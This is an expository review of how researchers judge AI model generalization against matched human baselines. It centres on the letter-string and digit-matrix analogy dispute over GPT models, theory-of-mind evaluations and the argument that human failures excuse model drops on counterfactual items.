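# Human parity versus humanlike mechanism as the standard for judging model generalization

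## What a matched human baseline is, and three standards for reading it

To test whether an AI model reasons or mostly repeats its training data, researchers often give it a familiar kind of problem and then an altered version. If the score falls, some conclude that the model never had the general skill. Others also give the altered problems to people, whose scores sometimes fall too. Researchers disagree about what this human comparison shows. They differ partly on the evidence and partly on what anyone should demand of a model.

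Suppose a model answers 90% of the original problems correctly and 60% of the altered ones. How to interpret that 30-point loss depends on how people do on the same two sets. If people go from 85% to 84%, the alteration barely affects them, and whatever went wrong is peculiar to the model. If people instead go from 85% to 57%, they lose 28 points and finish slightly behind the model. The altered problems may simply be harder, or people may rely on familiarity more than they like to think. Either way, anyone who treats a loss of this size as proof that the model cannot reason would have to say the same of people.

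Both patterns appear in real data. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect, which changes the right answer, produces similar failures in people and language models. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for conditional sentences. People's accuracy stayed fairly stable between control trials and trials that require pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words), while the models' accuracy fell substantially. This comparison is looser than one between a problem and its altered copy, but the pattern is the same.

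### The terms of the comparison

Generalization usually means carrying knowledge or skill over from particular instances to new contexts (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*). The disputes here mostly concern one route to it, abstraction, which means extracting from a few examples a rule or concept that holds beyond them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) explains abstraction with the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Finding that rule is abstraction within one puzzle. A solver can also abstract across puzzles, for example by recognising that two quite different rules both depend on what is inside a container and what is outside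 it.

A counterfactual item keeps the logic of a familiar problem but changes a convention it rests on. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its best-known form in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They write a task as a function *f* that turns an input into an output under background conditions *w*. An ordinary test varies the input, while theirs holds *f* fixed and varies *w*. For addition, *w* is the number base. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in base 10 and base 9, but 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9. Their other tasks include a programming language that counts list positions from 1 where Python counts from 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model had understood the new convention, they also asked it a much simpler question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

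The drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones. In the invented result, the model drops 30 points and people drop either 1 or 28, so the model's excess over people is either 29 points or 2. With a hundred altered items, the standard error on a score of 60% is about five points, so an excess of 2 is too small to support a conclusion.

A solver must also score high enough at the start for a drop to be visible. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, solved 0.17% of the test grids in puzzles about ordering. No alteration could visibly lower that score. This floor effect can make a very poor solver look perfectly robust.

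A matched human baseline is a set of results from people tested on the same items as the model, under conditions as similar as the experimenters could make them. Differences in those conditions can change the result of the comparison. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a case where people beat language models at keeping verbs in agreement with their subjects across deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the bare task. When Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Lampinen's study to make the same point about conditions.

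Even a well-matched baseline describes a particular sample of people tested under particular conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on ARC puzzles, acknowledges that its averages describe a paid worker recruited online "at the given pay rate", and that different pay, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed them. In the invented case, a researcher who paid for correct answers might have recorded 70% instead of 57%.

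That caution rests on an old distinction in cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats and scores well without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but panics and fails. A score can therefore overstate or understate competence. In their view, researchers consider both possibilities when they test people, but almost only the first when they test language models. A model may also fail despite having the ability under test, because the task requires something else, such as counting.

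Even without cheating, a model can give the right answer without finding the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row, and a person gave that rule. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as code numbers, said to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary, and the rule would fail if they were assigned differently.

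Accuracy also doesn't show which items a solver gets wrong or what wrong answers it gives, which together make up its error profile. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares part of this profile item by item, over 160 problems. People averaged 82.5% on the problems that the model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8%, which is below chance, on those it got wrong, so the same problems were hard for both. In the invented example, the model misses 40 of a hundred altered items and a typical person misses 43, but the two sets of misses could be nearly identical or have no item in common.

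Mechanism, finally, is the internal process by which a solver gets from problem to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to investigate it, using a story in which a boy, Maxi, leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Researchers can score a model's answer about where Maxi will look. They can test whether the model's internal activity encodes where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. Or they can alter that encoding and see whether the answer changes too. This last test gives the strongest evidence, because a model may encode information it never uses. Such evidence is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

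### Three answers to one question

What must be true of a model before anyone credits it with abstraction? People who accept every definition above still give rival answers.

On the parity standard, the model must do as well as people on the same items and lose no more than they do when the items change. The argument for this standard is that people and models should be judged the same way. People often make mistakes in abstract reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the logically correct answer, yet nobody infers from this that people cannot reason. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the double standard of measuring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. Raphaël Millière, in *Language Models as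 Models of Language* (2024), describes how this would apply to language models, with an evaluator expecting near-perfect accuracy from the model while dismissing people's errors as slips of performance.

The humanlikeness standard requires a model to score well and also to make humanlike errors or use a humanlike process. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the strongest short argument for it in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable, so examiners can write questions to catch them. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will expose the mistake. A model might misunderstand in a way that no person does and no examiner thought to test, and so pass the exam without having the concept.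 On this argument, a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

Under the absolute robustness standard, a system that has the abstraction should not do worse on altered items, regardless of how people do on them. Wu and colleagues expect a model with a general procedure for addition to do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, because the base is just a setting in that procedure. A large drop then suggests that the model's procedure works properly only for the familiar case. They doubt that people would do much worse given ample time, but their argument does not depend on this, since they regard human behaviour as "largely orthogonal" to what they want from a language model.

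Researchers do not always keep the standards separate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the absolute standard in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk, when she describes altered analogy problems, including some that use a rearranged alphabet, as variations "that should not affect a system that can robustly make analogies". But the same essay explains robustness in terms of variations that would not affect *humans'* answers, which makes humans the standard.

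The three standards can lead to different verdicts on the invented result. If people go from 85% to 84%, the model fails on both parity and absolute robustness. If people go from 85% to 57%, the model roughly passes on parity but still fails on absolute robustness, because a 30-point drop counts against it regardless of how people do. In either case, the averages aren't enough to apply the humanlikeness standard, whose defenders would want to see the wrong answers or some evidence of how the model reached the right ones.

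### Matching answers and matching computations

In research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel, people can accept the same data and still disagree. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from an ambiguity in the question. Suppose a person watches someone's action *A* and infers a mental state *M* through a computation *f*, and a model given the same *A* produces *M′* through a computation *f′*. The question can be whether *M* equals *M′* or whether *f* equals *f′*.

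Three claims can therefore hide behind the words "the model has theory of mind":

- The model gives the answers that people give.
- It gives them by the same computation that people use, whatever that is.
- It uses the same computation, and the computation is theory-like: a working model of how mental states cause actions, run backwards from the action to the mental state.

Each claim includes the one before it. The last could be false even of people, because psychologists have rival accounts. On one account, people use their own decision-making to simulate the other person's decision, while on another, they read mental states more or less directly from visible features.

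Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to explain why the weakest claim does not imply the stronger ones. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. A robot programmed only to move its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view would also pass. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for people. The robot passes through a process unrelated to recognition, and it remains reasonable to think that children pass in a different way. Similarly, a table of stored products gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, as long as the questions stay inside the table.

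Much of the conflict in the literature disappears once this ambiguity is recognized. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a newly recruited group of adults on nested questions such as "I think that you believe that she knows". OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, reached adult level overall and beat the adults at six levels of nesting. Sceptics point to a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models correctly predicted that Sam, who cannot see inside, would expect chocolate. When experimenters made the bag transparent, the models still predicted chocolate, even though Sam could now see the popcorn. The sceptics took this as a sign that the models had not been computing Sam's beliefs the way a person would. Hu and colleagues conclude that both findings can stand because the first concerns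 the models' answers and the second concerns the computation behind them. They think evaluations should target the computation.

The popcorn story also shows why they recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. Sceptics had assumed that such changes were trivial for humans. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tried them on human participants, who also did worse, though the models did significantly worse still. Hu and colleagues note that one can report this as "neither is perfect" or as "people are imperfect but better", and the numbers don't determine which description to use.

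The distinction between answers and computations does not map directly onto the three standards. Strictly matching people's answers includes matching their mistakes. Parity requires only correct answers, so GPT-4's superhuman score at six levels of nesting meets that standard even though it isn't a strict match. The humanlikeness standard covers both answers and computations, since it involves comparing error profiles and mechanisms. Whether to focus on answers or computations also depends on the purpose. Ilievski and colleagues consider it generally enough for people and AI systems working in teams to agree on the results of generalization, whatever the process.

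Comparing computations is harder than comparing scores, but researchers can start without examining a model's internals. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Since different strategies can produce equal earnings, the researchers also fitted rival mathematical accounts to the sequence of choices. One describes a player who repeats whatever has paid off, another a player who predicts the employer from past inspections, and a third a player who also anticipates how each move will influence the employer. The third fitted the human players best. Fitting the same accounts to a model's choices allows researchers to compare strategies as well as payoffs.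 The evidence is still behavioural, however, and the method can only rank the accounts the researchers tested.

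## The dispute over analogy problems in a rearranged alphabet

Since 2022, three research groups have argued over whether OpenAI's GPT models can solve letter-string analogies, which are small puzzles made of letters. All three groups have also given the puzzles to people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as an idealized setting for studying how people make analogies.

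### One problem in two alphabets

The solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved one step along the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example, and it gives i j k e. Researchers count i j k m as correct because people prefer it and because the rule behind it is more abstract, but "accuracy" on these problems always means agreement with an intended answer.

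Now suppose the alphabet runs like this:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? In this alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, so the last letter has again moved one step. The letters p, d, i, c and s are also consecutive, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who copies the change literally will answer p d i n, and one who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d. This is a counterfactual item because only the order of the letters is new.

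Replacing the last letter with its successor is one of six changes in the standard problem set. The others add the next letter to a sequence, replace the first letter with the one before it, delete a repeated letter, repair a sequence with one wrong letter, and sort a sequence with two letters swapped. Researchers can also use a third string that differs in kind from the first. After a b c d becomes a b c e, the third string might be i i j j k k l l, where the last pair has to change, or l k j i, where the order is reversed. Each such difference counts as one "generalization", and the two problems worked above have none.

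### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on such problems, all in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so where students got half the problems right, GPT-3 would get about 64%. Most of GPT-3's advantage came from problems with no generalizations. The same kinds of problems tended to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.7 between the students' accuracy and GPT-3's across problem subtypes.

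*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* also introduced the digit matrices, a task designed to be new to the model. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one empty cell, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. In an easy one, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, and the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students here too, although the best student solved every problem. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later repeated the work with Mixtral, a model with public weights, and confirmed the digit-matrix effects.

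GPT-3 had met the parity standard, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples or training on the task.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) disputed that the scores demonstrated the ability. Letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 may have seen them in training. The humanlike pattern of difficulty could also come from the training data, because people write down fewer solutions to hard problems, leaving a model less to learn from. To test this, Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet into the order printed above and lengthened the steps from one letter to two, so that q a h v becomes q a h m.

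The 121 students at the University of Washington scored about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, while GPT-3 fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. GPT-3 held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which never require a letter that isn't already in the string. Webb, who saw the new problems beforehand, had expected people to find them much harder as well.

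The experiment didn't test people on the shuffled alphabet with one-letter steps, so their results can't separate the effect of the alphabet from that of the longer step. The check that GPT-3 understood the new format was lenient. Hodel and West required only that it keep at least 30% of its original accuracy on a version with just one of the two alterations.

Their use of the human baseline doesn't fit the parity standard. They deny that a comparison with people can show whether a model reasons, since adults would outscore children on these problems and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason. They tested people to check the altered problems. If people had failed too, the problems might have been bad.

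### The larger test by Lewis and Mitchell

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar result in a first study in 2024, then ran a much larger one, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024; journal publication 2025). They recruited 263 people online, gave each of them 14 letter-string problems, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of problems. They varied the alphabet without lengthening the steps, using 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made entirely of symbols.

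They tried three wordings of the task for the models and kept the one that worked best. The models did worse with a rejected wording that closely followed the instructions people received, including a worked example. So the conditions were not strictly matched, and the difference favoured the models.

The accuracies below average over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
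|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

People lead GPT-4 by 30 points on the simplest problems and by 6 to 10 points on the rest. Every row mixes familiar and altered alphabets, so these gaps don't show how much accuracy anyone lost when the alphabet changed. To show that, Lewis and Mitchell plotted accuracy separately for each type of alphabet. On problems without generalizations, people's accuracy stayed roughly the same across alphabets, while all three models' accuracy fell, most steeply on symbols.

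The averages also cover different mixes of problems. Symbol problems make up 14% of the human answers in the first row but only 2% of the models'. In the second row, they make up about 28% of the human answers and 16% of GPT-4's. GPT-3's score there includes none, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model by then, so its near tie with people on one generalization compares results on different sets of problems. Since symbols were hard for the models in the first row and for people in the second, an equal mix would probably widen people's lead over GPT-4.

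People's accuracy also dropped substantially when symbols replaced letters in problems with one generalization, so the contrast between people's stable accuracy and the models' decline is clear only for the easiest problems. Lewis and Mitchell did not test symbols with two or three generalizations because they expected scores to be at least as low.

On the hardest problems, accuracy stayed about the same for people and models whichever letters moved. This may be only a floor effect, since people scored 26% and GPT-3.5 scored 8%.

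Low scores also make drops hard to compare. Going from two generalizations to three, people lose 5.7 points and GPT-3.5 loses 5.3. These drops are nearly equal in points, but people lose 18% of their correct answers and GPT-3.5 loses 40%. Whether the model is "as robust as people" here depends on whether one compares absolute or relative drops, and the data don't determine which is right.

A drop in score also has to come from rearranging the alphabet to count as a drop on counterfactual items. Adding a generalization makes the problem itself more complicated. So although people lose 40 points and GPT-4 loses 18 when problems go from no generalizations to one, this doesn't show that people are much more brittle on counterfactual items.

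GPT-3's win in the first study depended partly on the people it was compared with. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original test, GPT-3 scored about as it had before, but the people they recruited online did better than the UCLA students on problems without generalizations, where most of GPT-3's advantage had come from. They suggest that the procedure or the pool of participants explains the difference.

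### Subtracting one drop from another

In the original digit matrices, the empty cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position and, in a separate test, replaced the digits with symbols. They also varied another of the original tasks, in which the solver reads a short story and picks which of two others is the better analogy. In one example, a mule wants to find out whether some pears are rotten but cannot reach them. In the correct match, a girl wants to find out whether some records are bad but cannot afford them. The wrong match has the same girl and records but a different chain of causes. Lewis and Mitchell swapped the order of the two candidate stories and, separately, rewrote the correct one so that it no longer followed the first story sentence by sentence.

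The last column below subtracts people's drop from GPT-4's.

| Alteration | People | GPT-4 | Difference between drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix, blank moved | 71.5% to 77.1% | 81.0% to 47.7% | 38.9 points |
| Digit matrix, symbols for digits | 71.5% to 70.4% | 81.0% to 79.2% | 0.7 points |
| Stories, correct answer second instead of first | 78% to 78% | 100% to 72% | 28 points |
| Stories, correct answer reworded | 78% to 70% | 86% to 72% | 5 points |

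When the blank is moved, GPT-4 loses 33.3 points and people gain 5.6, a difference of 38.9 points. If every answer is treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is a little over two points. The true error is larger because each person answered ten problems, but no plausible correction would remove a difference this large. The human gain may not come from moving the blank, since different people solved the original and altered matrices and the second group may have been slightly better.

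When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the end of the grid, GPT-4 went from nearly ten points ahead of people to 29 points behind. It could identify the empty cell's position in all nine cases, so it had not misread the grid. GPT-4 may have done better with the blank in the last cell because the problem then becomes continuing a text, which is what language models learn to do, but Lewis and Mitchell did not test this.

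Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed the performance of people or the GPT models. The symbol set leaves out problems in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no natural order. Those problems tend to be harder, so leaving them out could hide a small loss. When Lewis and Mitchell compared each type of problem separately, people did worse only on problems with three rules, and the GPT models did slightly worse only on problems built from logical operations. Even on a single task, whether a model's performance drops evidently depends on which harmless change is tested.

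The story results are weaker evidence because there are only 18 stories. GPT-4's 28-point order effect amounts to five stories, though the original data give it some support: GPT-4 got 16 of 18 right when the correct answer came first and 11 when it came second. The rewording result supports very little. GPT-4 fell from 31 correct answers out of 36 to 26, a drop of about 14 points, while people fell by 8.5. The standard error on GPT-4's drop is about nine points, so the difference of about five points could easily be chance. GPT-4 also still scored slightly higher than people after the rewording.

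### GPT-4 with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to the first study by Lewis and Mitchell. They accepted that GPT models do badly with a shuffled alphabet but explained it differently. They argued that working in an unfamiliar alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, and that language models are bad at counting along lists. GPT-4 might therefore have understood the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions.

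They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run programs, without telling it to use code or think about positions. Given q a h v and q a h m, the model wrote code to look up the letters' positions in the rearranged alphabet and got 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17 (counting from zero). It concluded that the last letter had moved two places. To make the same change to k w b f, it used code to find the letter two places after f, which is t.

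For comparison, 99 people solved six problems each with one-letter steps, and another 97 solved six each with two-letter steps. GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right, far below the human average, but with code its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), the journal version of the reply, added two controls. They told the code-writing model not to run any code, and it scored 22.5%, about the same as ordinary GPT-4, so the improvement came from running code and not from some hidden difference between the two set-ups. They also let ordinary GPT-4 reason in writing before answering, which helped, but it still did much worse than both people and the version with code. The preprint's supplement addresses the concern that GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's problems, which were public by then, by testing the code version on a freshly shuffled alphabet. It did about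 as well as before.

It is well established that code made a large difference, but much less certain that it brought GPT-4 level with people. For the comparison between GPT-4 and people, the preprint gives P = 0.496 and the journal version gives P = 0.92. The second figure means that if the two were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 92% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal ability, but also with a range of differences in ability.

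The code version had only 120 problems, because its long and irregular answers had to be scored by hand. By the preprint's error counts, the model made 50 mistakes, so it scored 58%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The roughly 1,200 human answers add little uncertainty to the comparison. If the model were ten points worse than people, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference more than 40% of the time. To argue for equality, Webb and colleagues would have had to choose a tolerable gap in advance, say five points, and show that the whole range of plausible differences fell inside it. That would take several hundred scored problems.

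GPT-4 with code also performed very unevenly across problem types, which the overall score doesn't show. It missed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and nine out of ten that required extending a sequence by a two-letter step. In those nine cases, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. Webb and colleagues reasonably count this as further evidence that finding letters' positions was the obstacle.

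Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, answering in their larger study that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see that n comes after t. They had asked the models questions of that kind, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even where letters had moved, and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Webb and colleagues, using a later version of GPT-4 and a fully shuffled alphabet, found that it correctly stated the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time. Both results can be true, since identifying a neighbouring letter is easier than measuring a distance. Whether difficulty with intervals excuses the wrong answers is a separate question, and that excuse doesn't obviously apply to a digit matrix with the blank in a different cell.

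### What the wrong answers look like

The reply also used the model's errors as evidence. In the preprint, 23 of the 50 mistakes by GPT-4 with code, or 46%, followed a rule that fits the example but is less abstract than the intended one, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. Webb and colleagues compared this with 39% for people and took it as a sign that code makes the model's errors more humanlike. The journal version gives 38% for the model.

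The similarity is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The 39% isn't a matched baseline, because it comes from Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who worked with other alphabets, rather than from the 196 people in this experiment. The 46% is based on only 50 errors, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. Of the 23 errors that followed a valid alternative rule, 16 were on the one kind of problem that GPT-4 with code never got right. Only seven of its 30 errors on other problems followed such a rule.

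Without code, the errors looked less human. Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of wrong answers by hand:

| Type of error | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alternative rule | 39% | 6% | 22% |
| A rule that doesn't fit the example | 15% | 31% | 33% |
| No visible rule, but related to the string | 34% | 55% | 43% |
| No visible rule, unrelated to the string | 13% | 8% | 3% |

GPT-4 found the same literal rules that people did, but none of their more inventive ones. It also made some kinds of mistakes that people almost never made, such as reversing the string or reverting to the ordinary alphabet after being given a different one. Reverting is close to what one would expect from a solver whose skill depends on the familiar order, though Lewis and Mitchell do not report how often it happened.

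### Children and Greek letters

The participants in the studies above were all adults, most of them students or experienced online participants. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) also tested 42 children aged seven to nine in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, which appeared in a journal in 2026 with Mitchell among the authors. Children, adults and four models attempted short problems in the Latin alphabet, then similar ones in Greek letters and in a list of symbols.

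The children scored 62%, 66% and 67%. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 85%, 63% and 48%, going from 23 points ahead of the children to 19 behind. The other three models also lost accuracy at each step, while adults stayed around 90%. The children may have benefited from practice because the same rules recurred in each alphabet, but the models had a similar chance to learn, since their earlier problems and answers stayed in their context.

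This is the clearest case in the dispute where a model's accuracy and the drop in its accuracy on unfamiliar alphabets support different conclusions. Judged on the Latin alphabet alone, GPT-4o would rank well above an eight-year-old. The study also weakens the idea that models cannot navigate an unfamiliar list, at least for one model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was about equally good in all three alphabets at naming the letters just before and after a given one, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%.

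### Newer models

These systems are old. Lewis and Mitchell left out models trained to reason at length before answering because they wanted to check claims about simple prompts. No published study seems to have tested the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026 on the rearranged-alphabet problems alongside a matched human baseline. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, also note that the literature has no systematic assessment of systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor tasks.

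The closest recent papers address other questions. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) tests reasoning models on problems in the style of Raven's matrices, but not on the digit matrices that people solved. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses Webb's letter strings in the ordinary alphabet to study the inner workings of small models. Given two worked examples, both of its models largely solved the successor problems. Predecessor problems were harder, and on these one model, Gemma, produced the changed letter correctly only 24% of the time, though it always copied an unchanged one. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on a symbolic analogy task involving word meanings, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model fell short. However, those models are of the same generation as the ones above.

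Current models would probably do far better than GPT-4's 21.7%, because they routinely reason in writing and run code. Reasoning in writing helped GPT-4, and running code helped it much more. It is harder to predict whether current models' remaining errors would cluster where GPT-4's did, such as on repairing a sequence, or whether moving the blank in a digit matrix would still lower their accuracy. Only a new experiment that tests people and models on the same items could answer those questions.

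## What follows if people also do worse

People's accuracy also fell in parts of the analogy dispute, for example when symbols replaced letters in some of the harder problems. Researchers who defend language models often argue from human failures like this one. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A drop on altered items counts against reasoning only if reasoners would not drop.
2. People reason.
3. People drop on these items.
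4. So a model's drop on these items is not evidence that the model doesn't reason.

The psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan come close to this wording in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They found that irrelevant details misled both people and models, and they warn that applying the usual standard to people too leads to "the dubious conclusion that humans don't 'really reason' either". Van Duijn and colleagues note that holding models to standards people would not meet is also part of what Millière and Rathkopf call "anthropocentric bias".

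### How far a drop should lower belief

Suppose someone gives even odds that a model reasons, and expects scores on a certain test to drop for 80% of systems that don't reason and 20% of those that do. If the model's score drops, the belief that it reasons should fall from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), which is 20%. Now suppose people take the test, and their results suggest that scores drop for 70% of reasoners. The same drop by the model should then lower the belief only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 47%. How far the belief falls from 50% depends on the ratio between the two rates, known as the likelihood ratio.

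| Reasoners who drop | Non-reasoners who drop | Belief after a drop | Belief after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 47% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first premise is therefore too strong. A drop is still slight evidence against reasoning when 70% of reasoners drop, and it stops being evidence only when reasoners drop as often as non-reasoners do. The last column shows that if human failures make a drop uninformative, they do the same to a good result, so defenders of the argument cannot cite good results as evidence of reasoning.

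Weak evidence can also add up. Wu and colleagues found drops across eleven tasks. If the drops were independent and each had the 70-to-80 ratio, together they would lower belief to 19%, about as far as one clear failure on the first row. They are surely not independent, since a single weakness, such as losing track of an unusual instruction, could cause several of them. On these invented rates, belief should therefore fall to somewhere between 19% and 47%.

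The calculation also leaves out the size of the drop. If people lose 5 points and a model loses 40, both do worse, but the relevant question is how often a reasoner would lose 40. The third premise is also sometimes false. For example, moving the blank cell in a digit matrix lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points but did not lower people's scores.

### How badly people really did

How often people fail can depend on details as small as whether a sentence stays on the screen. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models and 400 people on short questions about who did what to whom. In one, Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly, and they had to say whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, because Molly did the kissing.

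People got about 90% right. GPT-4 got 83%, the downloadable models Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and the seven models together did no better than chance. The argument from human failure applies to these low scores on simple sentences in the same way as it does to drops from one version to another. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language. They attributed people's mistakes to processing limits and differences in interpretation, and saw no comparably straightforward explanation for the models' mistakes.

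Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people did so well because they could look back at the sentence after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. The half who saw the sentence and question together got 85.2% right, and the half who saw the question only after the sentence had disappeared got 73.0%. On one-word answers, Falcon had scored 76% and GPT-4 81%, while a version of OpenAI's newer model o1 got everything right. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), concludes that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated models.

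The 73% is a doubtful baseline for this purpose because a language model still has the whole sentence in its input when it answers. The people who could reread worked under conditions closer to the model's, and they scored above both Falcon and GPT-4. Goldberg and colleagues object that people mainly reread when they have failed to understand, so rereading hides poor comprehension. That is a good reason to prefer the 73% as a measure of how well people understand such sentences in one pass, but not to use it to estimate how often a reasoner in the model's position would fail. GPT-4 scored 4 points below the rereaders, a gap too small to mean much. Its 120 short answers give a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the actual margin is wider because those answers are repeats of only forty questions.

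Goldberg and colleagues make a stronger case against the questions themselves. Forty per cent of the items asked about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. If Molly kissed Donna, Donna quite possibly kissed Molly too, yet the answer key counts "yes" as an error. People made more of these errors on such items, as did Google's Bard and Gemini, two of the weakest models. The human results show that the test is faulty here, and those items shouldn't count against anyone. Goldberg and colleagues also had two people review the models' longer answers, and judged that the original study had scored a quarter of them ungenerously or wrongly.

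An average also doesn't show whether some people never fail. Dentella and colleagues point out that 51 of their 400 participants made no mistakes, whereas even GPT-4, the best model, made some. If those 51 people had understood the sentences in a way that ruled out error, the overall human failure rate would be a bad guide to what a good reasoner does.

But luck could explain most of the perfect scores. Each participant saw only 20 of the 40 questions. If everyone had the same 90% chance on every question and always repeated their first answer, 12% of participants, or about 49 people, would get a perfect score. GPT-4 was given all 40 questions, and someone with a 90% chance on each would get them all right only 1.5% of the time. People did occasionally change their answers, which makes perfect scores rarer, so some participants probably were better than others. Retesting the 51 perfect scorers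 on new questions would have settled how much was luck.

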